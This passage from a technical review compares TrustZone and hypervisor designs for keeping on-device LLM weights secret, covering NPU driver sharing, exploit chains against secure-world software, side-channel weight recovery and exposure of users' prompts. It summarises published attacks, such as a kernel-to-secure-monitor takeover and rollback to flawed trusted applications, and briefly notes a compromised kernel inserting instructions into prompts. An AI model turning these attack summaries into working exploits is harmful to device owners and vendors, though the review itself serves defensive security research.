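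Without one of these, a phone maker has to choose between cold starts of several seconds and a slowdown of about 2%. Turning translation off and accepting the cold starts makes sense if people use the assistant a few times a day. Keeping some layers loaded is probably worth the slowdown if they use it constantly, or if the phone runs pKVM anyway.

### What a direct comparison would need

Wu and colleagues compared FlexServe with their own contiguous design, not with TZ-LLM itself. The worked example suggests that a better allocator would remove a good part of the advantage they measured for FlexServe.

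A fair test would run both systems on the same device, with the same kernel, inference program and NPU software. The contiguous allocator should have four threads, and the background apps should actively use their memory instead of just occupying it. The test should run on a phone with its own flash storage, because storage determines whether a slow allocator delays the first token. TZ-LLM's board read its models from an NVMe drive, the kind that laptops use.

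Both systems should also keep the same amount of the model in memory between questions. The most useful new measurement would be how much apps slow down while the model is idle, with a few gigabytes of weights in hidden pages and translation on. The phone should have been in ordinary use for days, so that its memory is fragmented and updates occasionally interfere with allocation. The results should include the slowest starts, failed starts and visible stuttering in apps, because averages would hide the failures that Yescas and Singh describe.

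None of this looks especially difficult. TZ-LLM's code is public, and the two teams work at the same institute in Shanghai and have two authors in common.

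## Who controls the neural processor

A protected model needs temporary access to the NPU as well as to memory, because prefill on the CPU alone can take minutes. TZ-LLM and FlexServe both give the secure world use of the NPU for short periods and leave NPU management to the normal-world kernel. To start a protected job, TZ-LLM uses its own small driver in the secure world, while FlexServe runs the kernel's driver in a sandbox. FlexServe's approach avoids writing a second driver but relies on code that an attacker may already have altered.

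### Why prefill gains more

The NPU speeds up prefill far more than decode because prefill reuses each weight read from memory. With a 512-token prompt, the NPU does 512 multiplications per weight in prefill but only one in decode, where it spends most of its time waiting for the next weights.

On the board that Wu and colleagues used, the NPU took about 15 milliseconds per token to process a prompt (prefill) with Llama-3.1-8B. Reading the weights to decode one token takes a few tenths of a second on such a board, whether the NPU or the CPU cores do the arithmetic.

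A phone could therefore let the model use the NPU only for prefill and run decode on the CPU cores. Other apps could then use the NPU during most of a long answer, but decoding would be roughly a fifth slower. Neither team tried this approach, which would also keep the cores busier while other apps need them.

### Why the driver is the obstacle

A second full driver would add more than 60,000 lines of code to the secure world. It would also make every switch slow, because one driver would have to detach from the NPU and the other attach to it. Wang and colleagues found that this took 32 milliseconds, mostly to set the NPU's power and clock frequency and deal with Linux's device framework.

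That is too slow for frequent sharing. Llama-3-8B has seven weight matrices in each of its 32 layers, or 224 in all. If the phone ran the multiplication for each matrix as a separate NPU job and switched worlds before and after it, the restarts would take about 14 seconds per output token. The phone could instead keep the NPU in the secure world for all of prefill, but a camera app might then wait 13 seconds to use the NPU while the model processed a 512-token prompt.

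*sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a smartphone vendor whose whole NPU can switch into the secure world. The trusted operating system then needs the entire driver and has to clear the NPU's contents at each switch. Other vendors reserve one NPU core for secure tasks and leave another for ordinary apps. The reserved core sits idle when there is no secure work, and the model never gets the full NPU.

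### Earlier ways around the driver

Before anyone tried this with an LLM, researchers had worked on the same problem for the graphics processors (GPUs) in Arm devices.

*SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) keeps most of the software outside the secure world. The trusted part contains only the code that handles unencrypted data, about 1,000 of the 232,000 lines in Arm's neural network library. On a phone-class board, image models ran 16 to 172 times faster than without an accelerator, but three to five times slower than on an unprotected GPU. According to Wang and colleagues, SecDeep permanently makes the accelerator a secure device, which restricts what normal apps can do with it. SecDeep aims to protect the user's data and assumes that the model may be public.

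Park and Lin (2021), in *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone*, removed the GPU driver from the secure world. A neural network usually gives the GPU the same jobs in the same order every time, so developers can run it once on the full GPU software and record everything that passes between the processor and the GPU. A 30 KB program in the secure world then replays the recording with new inputs, resetting the GPU and clearing its state before and after each replay. Replay had 25% less delay than ordinary unprotected execution.

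The recording has to come from exactly the same GPU model, because even closely related models differ in details such as core count and page table format. Park and Lin counted around 80 mobile GPU models in use. They run the driver on a cloud server, where it controls the GPU in the user's phone over the network. Without optimization, recording a small neural network that reads handwritten digits took 117 seconds over a cellular connection, because the driver accessed the GPU's registers about 2,800 times and waited for each reply. Batching the accesses, predicting the replies and leaving out the model's data reduced recording times to between 10 and 40 seconds. The server never receives the weights or the user's input.

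An LLM is harder to record because prompts vary in length and attention has more to process as the conversation grows. A developer could probably record runs at a few standard prompt lengths, pad shorter prompts to fit, and run attention on the CPU. But resetting the whole accelerator before and after each replay works poorly on a phone where other apps use it between the model's jobs.

*StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) came closest to the later LLM designs. It leaves the GPU driver in the untrusted kernel, where the driver still allocates memory and schedules tasks. When a protected task is ready, the driver calls trusted code at EL3. That code first uses the stage-2 page table to block the kernel from the GPU's registers. It then starts the task only after checking that no hidden task is running, that the GPU's page table points only where it should, and that nobody has altered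 the task's code.

StrongBox added 1,366 lines of trusted code, compared with about 30,000 for moving the driver into TrustZone, and slowed GPU programs by 4.70% to 15.26%. However, its protected tasks had to fit in a fixed 256 MB region, far too small for an LLM. Wang and colleagues also object that StrongBox runs at EL3, the phone's most privileged level, and doesn't protect the inference program itself from tampering.

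### TZ-LLM's two drivers

TZ-LLM also divides control of the NPU between trusted code and an untrusted driver. To run a job, the trusted code prepares the NPU's commands and buffers in memory, writes a few registers, and responds to the interrupt when the NPU finishes. These steps involve the model's secrets but need little code. Most of the code manages power, clock frequency and the queue of jobs, and it can stay in the untrusted driver because it doesn't need access to the secrets.

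TZ-LLM therefore starts protected jobs from a secure-world driver of about 1,000 lines and leaves the management to the ordinary Linux driver, which needed 167 extra lines. Wang and colleagues call this a *co-driver* design. The two drivers coordinate through *shadow jobs*, which are empty entries in the Linux driver's queue:

1. The TA prepares the real job in secure memory.
2. The secure driver gives the job a sequence number and sends a matching shadow job to the Linux driver.
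3. The Linux driver queues the shadow job alongside other apps' jobs.
4. When the shadow job's turn comes, the Linux driver calls the secure driver, which takes over the NPU, checks the real job and runs it.
5. When the NPU finishes, the secure driver returns it to the normal world and reports the shadow job as complete. The Linux driver then starts the next job in the queue.

The Linux driver remains attached to the NPU throughout, so neither driver has to restart.

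In step 4, the secure driver takes over the NPU in a fixed order. It first uses the TZPC to block the normal world from the NPU's registers and directs the NPU's interrupts to the secure world. It then waits for any normal-world job to finish. Finally, it sets the TZASC to let the NPU access secure memory.

TZ-LLM's secure driver first blocks the kernel's access to the NPU's registers, then waits for any running job to finish, and then gives the NPU access to secure memory. If the driver waited before blocking the registers, a compromised kernel could start a new job just after the driver had found the NPU idle. If it opened secure memory before the wait was over, a job that the kernel had started earlier could copy weights into normal memory. To return the NPU safely, the driver has to close secure memory before the kernel regains access to the registers.

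The kernel still decides when each shadow job runs, so it could try to run one twice, run two in the wrong order, or ask for a job that the TA never prepared. The secure driver launches a job only if the TA has prepared it, it hasn't run yet, and its sequence number is the next one due. Without these checks, the NPU could process a buffer before it held the right data. The resulting errors might carry fragments of weights or earlier text into the model's output.

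The secure driver is an unprivileged program. The trusted operating system lets it access the NPU's registers but not other secure devices, and lets the NPU access only the memory regions that hold the model's data. A flaw in the driver could therefore expose the model, but it shouldn't expose another trusted application's encryption keys.

A compromised kernel can still time the model's jobs, which may reveal the model's structure but not its weights. Separating management from data also leaves the Linux driver in control of the NPU's power and frequency, so an attacker might be able to cause errors by pushing the NPU outside its safe operating range.

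### What TZ-LLM's sharing costs

The world switches and changes to hardware settings took up 1.6% to 2.7% of the time to first token and 2.3% to 5.7% of decoding time. The share is probably larger in decoding because each job processes one token and finishes sooner, while a switch takes just as long.

Wang and colleagues also ran the LLM alongside two vision programs that use the NPU: YOLOv5, which detects objects, and MobileNet, which classifies images. Programs that share an NPU slow each other down even when they are all in the normal world. Sharing the NPU between worlds slowed the vision programs by at most another 3.8% and the LLM by at most another 3.0%.

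Few users would notice a difference of that size. But these are averages of how much work each program completed, so they don't show whether an occasional camera frame arrived late because the NPU was busy with a long job for the model.

### FlexServe's sandboxed driver

FlexServe protects the NPU with the same monitor that hides the model's memory. To put the NPU into protected mode, the monitor removes the NPU's registers and the Linux NPU driver's code and data from the normal world's stage-2 page table. It maps them in a second stage-2 table, which forms a sandbox. When the secure world needs to run a job, the monitor switches to the sandbox's table and the driver starts the job there. During this time, the SMMU limits the NPU to the model's hidden pages. To leave protected mode, the monitor returns the driver and registers to the kernel and restricts the NPU to ordinary memory again.

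Changing modes takes 0.21 milliseconds, about 150 times less than restarting the driver. Starting a job takes 1.28 milliseconds instead of 1.26.

At 0.21 milliseconds per switch, entering and leaving protected mode for each of 224 multiplications would add about 94 milliseconds to every output token, while doing so once per token would add 0.4 milliseconds. FlexServe should therefore run the model's jobs in groups, though longer groups make other apps wait longer. Wu and colleagues measured the switch without other apps competing for the NPU, so they have no figure to compare with TZ-LLM's 3.8%.

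### Is launching a job really stateless?

The sandbox protects the driver only while the NPU is in protected mode. The rest of the time, the kernel controls the driver, and an attacker may have controlled the kernel for days. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the driver keeps some state from that time. They argue that this state can't affect a protected job because launching is *stateless*, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the driver did before.

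That may well be true of an unmodified driver. But an attacker with kernel privileges can rewrite the driver's instructions, and altered instructions can misbehave without any leftover state. The attacker could also change only the addresses the driver uses to find the NPU's registers or its own functions. The FlexServe paper doesn't describe any check of the driver before it enters the sandbox. The hash that guards against tampering covers the part of the monitor that runs at EL2, not the driver.

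An altered driver would still have trouble stealing the weights. It could make the NPU run any job, but the SMMU would stop the NPU from writing to ordinary memory, and the monitor wipes hidden pages before the kernel can read them. The attacker would need an indirect route, such as having the driver run jobs whose duration depends on secret values and record the times in its own data, which the kernel can read after the NPU leaves protected mode. Extracting 8 GB of weights this way would probably be too slow to be practical, but extracting a short conversation might be feasible.

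The answers are less well protected. An altered driver could change what the assistant tells the user by skipping a job or running the wrong one. FlexServe is meant to prevent tampering as well as theft, and it attaches a signed proof to each response to show that the response came from the stated input and model. But the inference program creates that proof after the NPU finishes, so the program could sign a response based on corrupted results. The stateless argument is therefore weak for integrity. Confidentiality depends mainly on the SMMU.

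This looks fixable. When a request arrives, the monitor could check the driver's code against a known hash, then keep the kernel from changing it until stage-2 translation is off again. Like the existing check of the monitor, this shouldn't noticeably delay an answer. Trusted code could also inspect the NPU's registers and commands before each launch, as StrongBox does for a GPU. That would catch altered data as well as altered code, but require some chip-specific code in the monitor.

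### Data left inside the NPU

The NPU has state separate from the driver's. Most NPUs contain a *scratchpad*, a small, fast memory for the weights and activations currently in use. The TZASC and SMMU can't protect the scratchpad because they check only accesses to main memory.

Feng and colleagues point to LeftoverLocals, a flaw that lets one program read what another has left in an accelerator's local memory. Researchers used it to listen in on another user's LLM session, and it affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. If a phone's NPU has a similar flaw, a compromised kernel could wait for one of the model's jobs to finish, then run its own job to read the data left in the scratchpad.

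Neither the TZ-LLM paper nor the FlexServe paper describes clearing the scratchpad before the NPU returns to the normal world. Testing is needed to determine whether one job can read another's data on the Rockchip NPU. ASGARD, the virtual machine design, resets the NPU when its guest releases it, and Park and Lin's replayer does the same for the GPU.

Feng and colleagues found that clearing the scratchpad reduced performance by more than 25% when the NPU switched between tasks frequently, because the NPU had to save unfinished work and restore it later. TZ-LLM lets each job finish before the NPU changes worlds, so it might only need to overwrite the scratchpad, which should take less time.

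Feng and colleagues solve this by changing the hardware. Each scratchpad line gets an extra bit that marks it as secure or normal. In the simplest case, where a scratchpad belongs to one NPU core, the core can't read a line whose mark differs from its own, but it can overwrite the line, which also changes the mark. Leftover weights are therefore unreadable even if nobody clears them. The design also adds registers that limit which memory the NPU can access. The driver and scheduler can remain untrusted.

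With these changes, secure and normal jobs can use different parts of the NPU at the same time instead of taking turns. In a hardware prototype, the protection caused no measurable slowdown, compared with up to 20% for existing access checks, and added less than 1% to the hardware. But the prototype used an open-source NPU with a RISC-V processor, and phones would need new chips. *SecNPU*, by Peng, Yang and colleagues, also proposes new hardware, specifically for LLMs, which increases chip area by 1.63% and power use by 6.6%. The design is for a separate NPU with its own memory, so it solves problems that most phones don't have.

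### From development boards to phones

TZ-LLM and FlexServe ran on the same family of Rockchip boards, so neither shows how hard it would be to support another NPU. As Android Authority notes, phones use several NPU designs, each with its own development tools, and offer developers little low-level access.

Besides the kernel driver, an NPU needs software that translates the model's operations into NPU commands, and vendors often keep this software closed-source. Rockchip's runs a whole model as a black box, so Wu and colleagues could not add their own loading and caching to it. They instead used reverse-engineered code for matrix multiplication and had to work around the NPU's limit of addressing 4 GB at a time. An outside developer would probably have to do similar work for every chip family, but a chip maker could supply the missing code.

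Wang and colleagues examined an open-source Linux driver for Qualcomm NPUs and concluded that they could extract a small secure driver from it, but they did not build one. Such a driver would also need a source of NPU commands that works in the secure world. A developer could prepare the commands in advance on a trusted machine, much as Park and Lin record GPU jobs, so that the TA only has to supply the memory addresses. ASGARD avoids this problem because its guest can run the vendor's Linux software, including the closed parts.

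Whether a phone already runs a hypervisor also affects which design fits. Deng and colleagues could use stage-2 page tables freely in StrongBox because, in 2022, most Arm phones and similar devices didn't run a hypervisor. On an Android phone with pKVM, StrongBox and FlexServe would both conflict with the hypervisor, and FlexServe's sandbox would have to become part of pKVM. TZ-LLM should be easier to add because it switches the NPU through TrustZone's controllers. The phone maker would still have to make sure that pKVM allowed the calls between the two drivers and that pKVM and the secure world used the same rules for control of the NPU's SMMU.

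TZ-LLM also needs an NPU that trusted software can switch between TrustZone's normal and secure worlds while the phone is running. Feng and colleagues describe a vendor that has built one, so this is possible on a commercial phone, but a phone maker would need to check that each chip supports it.

### What Android 17 changes

Until recently, Android had no central way to decide which app should use the NPU. Apps and system services sent their work directly to the vendor's software, so a background app loading a large model could slow down the camera. Android's *NPU manager* describes a system service, added in Android 17, that coordinates their use of the NPU.

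An app now requests permission from the service before it loads a model, and gives the model's approximate size and priority. The service can later request that the app unload the model if the phone gets too hot or a foreground app needs the NPU. It also passes each app's priority to the vendor's driver, which can pause a less important job. Apps written for Android 17 must declare any use of the NPU.

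None of this isolates the NPU from the kernel, because the service runs in the normal world and an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore or change its decisions. The service does help with scheduling, which TZ-LLM already leaves to the normal world. The app that represents the protected model could request permission like any other app, and its shadow jobs could carry the priority that Android assigns. A request to unload the model could also prompt the TA to release its last layers.

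If the driver paused a protected job halfway through and gave the NPU to another app, that app might find the model's weights or activations in the scratchpad. A phone maker should therefore allow pauses only between the model's jobs. This shouldn't delay other apps much if each job is a single matrix multiplication, but some vendor software submits an entire model as one job, which the maker would have to split.

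## How far the protected side can itself be trusted

TZ-LLM and FlexServe both assume that the secure world stays intact after the kernel is compromised, but on real phones it sometimes doesn't. Researchers who started with control of the kernel have taken over the secure monitor of an ordinary Xiaomi phone, and many fully updated phones still load trusted applications (TAs) with publicly known flaws.

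An attacker who uses a flaw in one TA to compromise the trusted operating system gains access to all the memory of both worlds, according to *ReZone* (2022). The paper proposes using features of existing chips to restrict that access. Neither TZ-LLM nor FlexServe includes such a restriction.

### From the kernel to the secure monitor

*Not To Be Trusted* describes a takeover of a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11S that researchers presented in December 2025. Like TZ-LLM and FlexServe, it assumes an attacker who already controls the kernel. The researchers got that control by unlocking the phone through Xiaomi's developer program, which took about a week. An owner who wanted to steal a model could do the same.

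They combined three weaknesses:

- **An old signed application.** The phone accepted an outdated version of a TA that MediaTek, the chip maker, had since fixed. The old version still had a valid signature, and the phone didn't check whether a newer one existed.
- **A type confusion.** The old TA treated data from the normal world as a different kind of data without checking it, which allowed the researchers to run their own code inside the TA.
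- **Excessive permissions.** The TA could use another secure-world service to reach any physical memory, including the secure monitor's.

They also found a memory flaw in a second service, which would have given them a longer route if the permissions had been tighter.

From the secure monitor, the researchers made the phone accept any PIN and copied the device key that protects streamed films. The phone wasn't running a protected LLM, but an attacker with this access could have read decrypted weights or a KV cache anywhere in memory. The film key is a close parallel to a secret model, because a company is trying to keep both from the phone's owner.

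The phone's trusted operating system, BeanPod, uses a microkernel, a very small core that runs other services as separate processes with limited permissions. This structure should have contained the break-in, but the permissions were too broad. A small trusted core therefore doesn't guarantee that the effects of a flaw in one trusted application (TA) will stay within it.

### Fixed flaws that phones still load

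Secure boot doesn't prevent a phone from loading an old TA, because TAs load after the phone has started, from files that the normal world controls. To reject old versions, the trusted operating system needs a version counter for each TA, in storage that the kernel can't alter. It compares the counter with the version number in the signed file and refuses anything older. The phone maker has to raise the version number when it fixes a serious flaw.

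Most makers weren't doing this when Busch, Mao and Payer, in *Spill the TeA*, examined 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from five Android manufacturers. They extracted 35,541 trusted applications (TAs), many of them repeats, and looked for 37 publicly known flaws. With the latest firmware, 29 of the 51 models would still load at least one vulnerable TA. The phones included the Redmi Note 11S, and BeanPod's TA format had no version counter.

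Samsung was the only one of the five that used counters to block old versions. When it blocked versions with a known flaw, the update arrived an average of 99 days after the flaw became public. The average was zero days for one group of older phones but 245 for a later group. After fixing a critical flaw in a TA for protected video, Samsung raised the counter on one inexpensive phone but not on three other models that shared the code. The raised counter gave attackers a clue to the flaw, and the researchers successfully attacked one of the three models, the Galaxy S10.

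Newer phones may be better at blocking outdated trusted applications (TAs). Samsung regularly raised the rollback counters on the Galaxy S21 and S22. Since the Pixel 6, Google has shipped TAs only as part of the signed firmware, which prevents anyone from substituting an old file but also prevents other companies from adding their own TAs.

Version checks matter more with an LLM because inference software changes often. If a vendor fixes a flaw in its LLM TA but the phone still accepts the old version, an attacker could load that version and exploit the flaw. TZ-LLM's trusted operating system gives the model's decryption key only to the LLM TA, but a vulnerable old version is also a genuine LLM TA. The phone should therefore require a minimum version before it releases the key.

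Many flaws also remain undiscovered. Outsiders have trouble testing TAs because phones run only signed ones and offer little access for debugging. *TÄMU* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran TAs on an ordinary computer by imitating the services that a trusted operating system provides. It tested 30 TAs with many automatically generated inputs and found 17 previously unknown flaws in 11 of them.

Some flaws come from the standard that trusted applications (TAs) follow. Busch, Mao and Payer (2024), in *GlobalConfusion*, traced type confusions to a check that GlobalPlatform, the standards body, had left optional for developers. They demonstrated a fix on OP-TEE, and GlobalPlatform has since made the check explicit. FlexServe uses OP-TEE and GlobalPlatform's interface, so a commercial version would need this check too.

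These findings are worse news for a company with secret weights than for most users. Someone who wants a particular person's conversations has to break into that person's phone, but a model thief can choose the weakest phone that runs the model and needs to succeed only once, because every phone has the same weights. A company could reduce this risk by sending the model only to phones that prove they run current software, as Abdollahi and colleagues proposed for realms. This would exclude phones with known flaws, but it wouldn't help against a flaw that only the thief knows about.

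### A flaw before Android starts

The usual threat model also assumes that the phone boots cleanly. In March 2026, MediaTek disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-20435, in its *preloader*, software that runs early in the boot process. MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) lists 35 affected chips and describes a logic error that may let an attacker read the device's unique identifiers. The attacker needs physical access to the phone, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026), which records no known exploitation.

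The security team at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, exploited the flaw by connecting a CMF Phone 1 to a laptop and broke the phone's basic protections in 45 seconds, according to Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds*. Without starting Android, the attack recovered the PIN, decrypted the phone's storage and extracted the secret phrases that control cryptocurrency wallets.

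The vulnerability sounds much worse than its official rating of medium severity. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) gives it a score of 4.6 out of 10, partly because the attacker must have the phone in hand. This requirement gives little protection against an attacker who owns the phone or has stolen it.

Ledger linked the problem to MediaTek phones that use Kinibi, a trusted operating system made by Trustonic. Trustonic denied that its software was at fault. In Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones*, Trustonic said the same version of Kinibi was unaffected on other makers' chips and that not all MediaTek chips use it. Trustonic declined to confirm whether the CMF Phone 1 does.

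The public evidence favors Trustonic. MediaTek's bulletin places the error in the preloader, and MediaTek supplied the fix to phone makers on January 5, 2026. Where the error lies matters little to users, because a sound trusted operating system can't protect a phone if the software that starts before it leaks the secrets that system relies on.

The demonstration doesn't show that an attacker could steal an LLM this way. No model is in memory before Android starts, so the attacker would have to decrypt the model file. In TZ-LLM, that requires a key protected by the phone's hardware, and it isn't clear from the public descriptions whether the flaw exposes such keys. Saved conversations are more clearly at risk if they are in the storage that the attack decrypts.

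### Why a hypervisor does not avoid the problem

A protected virtual machine (pVM) keeps the model out of the secure world but still depends on the secure world for protection. The stage-2 page table that hides the pVM from Android doesn't restrict the secure monitor, which can also alter the hypervisor.

An attacker who takes over the monitor, as the researchers did on the Redmi, could therefore read a model in a pVM as easily as one in TrustZone. pKVM inspects calls to TrustZone, but this might not prevent the attack, because pKVM has to allow ordinary requests, and a request that exploits a flawed TA may look ordinary. Realms will protect a model from a compromised trusted operating system, but not from a compromised monitor.

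FlexServe is exposed in the same way, because secure-world software needs access to its hidden pages to run the model.

### How much code has to be correct

All the designs try to limit the code they trust, but their published counts of that code leave out different parts. The table includes the inference program in the trusted code because it handles the decrypted weights.

| System | Code that isolates the model | Inference program | Also trusted |
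|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Trusted operating system, about 17,100 lines; NPU driver, about 1,000 | llama.cpp (size not reported), 1,200 new lines, and the OpenSSL library | Secure monitor |
| FlexServe | Its own monitor, about 4,500 lines; OP-TEE (size not reported) | 8,300 lines | Existing EL3 firmware, other TAs, and the Linux NPU driver |
| ASGARD | Hypervisor, about 14,200 lines | A 17.4 MB guest image with its own Linux kernel and NPU software | The whole secure world |

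These figures don't show which system has the smallest amount of trusted code. TZ-LLM adds only 112 lines to the trusted operating system, but it also brings in all of llama.cpp. FlexServe's inference program is small partly because it supports only the Llama 3 and Qwen3 model families, and supporting more would add code. ASGARD's hypervisor is fairly small, but its guest contains an entire Linux kernel.

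TZ-LLM does not trust other TAs and is meant to survive a flaw in one, while FlexServe trusts all the secure-world components. The first step of the attack on the Redmi, exploiting a flaw in an unrelated TA, would therefore violate FlexServe's assumptions immediately. It would violate TZ-LLM's only once the attacker also got past the trusted operating system, which was not hard on that phone.

A flaw in the inference program can expose the model even if the isolation works. If a malformed request let an attacker run code inside the TA, that code could decrypt the weights and copy them to normal memory. The TZASC wouldn't prevent this, because secure-world software is allowed to write to normal memory. A pVM guest could similarly leak its model through the memory it shares with Android.

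Line counts alone are a poor guide to this risk. Code that parses prompts matters more than code that only reads the installed model's description, because an attacker can send prompts freely, whereas TZ-LLM checks the model file for changes. A vendor could probably improve security more by removing the parts of llama.cpp that its model doesn't use than by cutting another few dozen lines from the trusted operating system.

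### The keys and payment data already there

The secure world also holds fingerprints, payment data and encryption keys. Phone makers have reason to worry about adding a program as large and fast-changing as an assistant, because a flaw in it could expose that data.

Wang and colleagues say that a compromised trusted application (TA) running the LLM still couldn't read the memory of other TAs or of the trusted operating system, because that system gives each TA separate page tables. The limits on the NPU's memory access would also stop the compromised TA from using the NPU to copy another application's keys.

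Limits on what each trusted application (TA) can access are a good safeguard if the trusted operating system enforces them correctly. BeanPod, one such operating system, was supposed to keep TAs apart, but one TA could reach all of memory through a service with overly broad powers. An LLM TA needs some unusual powers because it has to resize secure memory and start jobs on the NPU. TZ-LLM lets the TA change only the end of its own memory regions, and a phone maker that adapts the design would have to keep that restriction.

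A protected virtual machine (pVM) is safer for the keys already held in the secure world, because an attacker who takes over the guest is still outside that world. To get the keys, the attacker would have to break the hypervisor or find a flaw in a trusted application that the guest can reach. This is a strong reason to prefer a pVM if a phone maker's main concern is protecting payment data from a faulty assistant, even though the model inside the pVM still depends on the secure world.

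### Forged replies from the kernel

Even a flawless TA depends on the kernel for some services, which leaves it open to Iago attacks. TZ-LLM relies on the kernel for four services and checks each one:

| Service | What a dishonest kernel could do | TZ-LLM's check |
|---|---|---|
| Providing memory | Offer a block in the wrong place | The trusted operating system accepts only a block adjacent to the last one |
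| Reading the model file | Return altered data | The TA verifies checksums |
| Scheduling NPU jobs | Repeat, reorder or invent jobs | The secure driver checks that each job is ready, new and next in sequence |
| Scheduling processor threads | Run threads in an order that corrupts results | The trusted operating system manages the locks between threads |

The kernel can alter the encrypted weights until the TZASC protects them, so the TA has to verify the checksums after that point. Otherwise, the kernel could replace the weights after the TA checks them but before it uses them.

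FlexServe has a similar problem because it borrows scattered memory pages from the kernel. A compromised kernel might lend the same page twice, so that new weights overwrite part of the KV cache, or lend a page that belongs to the monitor. The monitor can prevent this by keeping its own record of each page's owner and checking it before accepting a page.

Such checks are easier to get right when the kernel returns a simple result. Verifying whether two blocks are adjacent takes a few lines of code, but checking the work of a complete NPU driver would be much harder.

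### What the kernel can still observe

A compromised kernel can learn about a model without reading its memory. When TZ-LLM requests memory for a *tensor*, or block of weights, it reveals the tensor's size. These sizes, like the timing of NPU jobs, may reveal the model's structure, but not the values of its weights.

Most private fine-tunes have the same structure as the public model the company started from, so their structure is already known. Hiding the structure matters more to a company that has designed its own network. Wang and colleagues suggest doing this with dummy loading and dummy computation. Both would take time, and dummy loading would especially slow down short prompts, where the user is already waiting for data to load from storage.

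The order in which a system loads weights can also reveal something about the text. With a mixture-of-experts model, a kernel that saw which experts the phone loaded could infer something about the prompt. TZ-LLM hides which experts are used by loading all of them. If FlexServe kept only the most frequently used experts in memory, as Wu and colleagues suggest it could, requests for the missing ones would go through the kernel's storage system. A private assistant might therefore have to load some experts it doesn't need.

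Wang and colleagues say they know of no public report of anyone stealing an on-device LLM's weights through a side channel, which is reassuring about current attacks. But researchers have already recovered the weights of smaller networks from a different TEE.

### Weights recovered from Intel SGX

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on small neural networks inside Intel SGX. SGX prevents the operating system from reading protected memory, but the operating system still controls the program's page tables and can interrupt the program after every instruction. The attack used this control to record which memory pages the program accessed and in what order.

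The leak came from *activation functions*, which a network applies to the sums of its weighted inputs. Many of these functions calculate an exponential, and common software takes a different code path when the exponential's input is very large or very small. The researchers could vary an input to the network until the path changed, which showed them where a neuron's sum crossed a known threshold. Each crossing gave one equation for the neuron's weights, and with enough equations they could solve for all the weights.

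The attack's main target was a network with 11 inputs. The attack recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in the network's first layer, with an average error below 1% after about 20 runs of the network per value. In deeper layers, it could recover only partial information.

An LLM would be a much harder target. At 20 runs per weight, even one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take about 336 million runs, or more than ten years at one run per second, unless attackers found a way to test many neurons at once. The attack also relies on feeding extreme numbers directly into the network, but LLM users can supply only tokens, and the model normalizes the resulting numbers before each layer. Spielman and colleagues haven't tested a transformer, and they acknowledge that normalization or quantization might block their fast search.

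TrustZone removes one of the attack's main tools: the trusted operating system controls a TA's page tables, so the kernel can't watch individual page accesses. But the kernel can still interrupt the TA's threads, and the two worlds share parts of the processor, such as caches. Spielman and colleagues think that precise enough cache measurements could replace page traces, though with more noise. They also note that others have demonstrated the stepping and page tracking that the attack needs on AMD and Intel systems that protect whole virtual machines.

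The attack therefore can't be copied directly to TZ-LLM or FlexServe, but their inference software may well have the same underlying weakness. The remedy is to write code that follows the same path and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret values are, as good encryption libraries do. Optimized machine-learning code sometimes does this by accident, because it avoids branches for speed. But Spielman and colleagues found that whether it does could depend on the library, the processor and the compiler settings. A vendor should check the compiled program it ships, starting with the functions that run on the processor cores instead of the NPU.

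### Attacks on the hardware

TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone with physical access to the phone can try to read the memory chips directly. One way is a *cold-boot attack*, which works because memory keeps its contents briefly after losing power. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to future hardware with memory encryption.

Until phones have that hardware, keeping decrypted weights in memory between questions gives a thief more time to attack. Caching the weights in encrypted form would shorten that time.

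Memory encryption wouldn't stop every physical attack. In 2025, Ledger's team completely compromised MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 using *fault injection*, which deliberately disturbs a running chip. MediaTek replied that such attacks were outside the chip's intended threat model. That exclusion may be reasonable for a phone that protects its owner's messages from remote attackers, but a company that ships valuable weights can't rely on it, because the company is giving every potential thief the hardware to experiment on.

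## How much of the user's data is protected

TZ-LLM and FlexServe both aim to keep a model's weights secret, but when an ordinary Android app sends the request, both leave the prompt and the answer in memory that the kernel can read. Wang and colleagues designed TZ-LLM to protect the model from its user, whereas Wu and colleagues also want FlexServe to protect the user's input and the model's output.

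### One prompt, from keyboard to answer

Suppose a user asks the assistant to draft a reply to a message from a doctor. The table shows the text's path through a phone whose kernel an attacker controls.

| Stage | Can the kernel read the text? | Can the kernel alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on the screen | Yes, its touchscreen driver receives the position of every tap | Yes, it can add or drop taps |
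| Assembling the prompt in the assistant app | Yes, along with the doctor's message | Yes, it can insert instructions the user never typed |
| Handing the prompt to the secure world | Yes | Yes |
| Running the model | No | Not in TZ-LLM; possibly in FlexServe, through a modified NPU driver |
| Returning the answer to the app | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the answer on the screen | Yes | Yes |
| Saving the conversation | Yes, once the user has unlocked the phone | Yes |

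In FlexServe, the app opens a session through GlobalPlatform's standard interface and can check that it has reached the genuine inference program, but the kernel can copy the prompt before the app sends it. Encrypting the prompt before sending it would not help, because the app holds both the plaintext and the key in memory that the kernel controls. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that existing TrustZone systems share it.

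The problem extends beyond these two systems. In their survey, Huang and colleagues treat the integrity of user input as a separate requirement, from when a phone captures the data until the model receives it. They find that TEE defenses mainly protect the stored model and the running inference.

### What the user still gains

An attacker who takes over the kernel can read the current conversation but may not be able to recover earlier ones from the model's memory. FlexServe keeps the KV caches of earlier conversations in pages hidden from the kernel and encrypts the caches before returning those pages. It also encrypts and saves old caches when the phone is mostly idle.

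A stolen cache can reveal the user's text. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that someone who reads the cache may also be able to reconstruct the model's instructions, and that someone who alters it can change the model's behavior without changing the visible prompt. Encryption alone doesn't prevent alteration, because the kernel controls the storage and could return a damaged or outdated page. The secure world therefore has to check that each page it reads back is intact and current.

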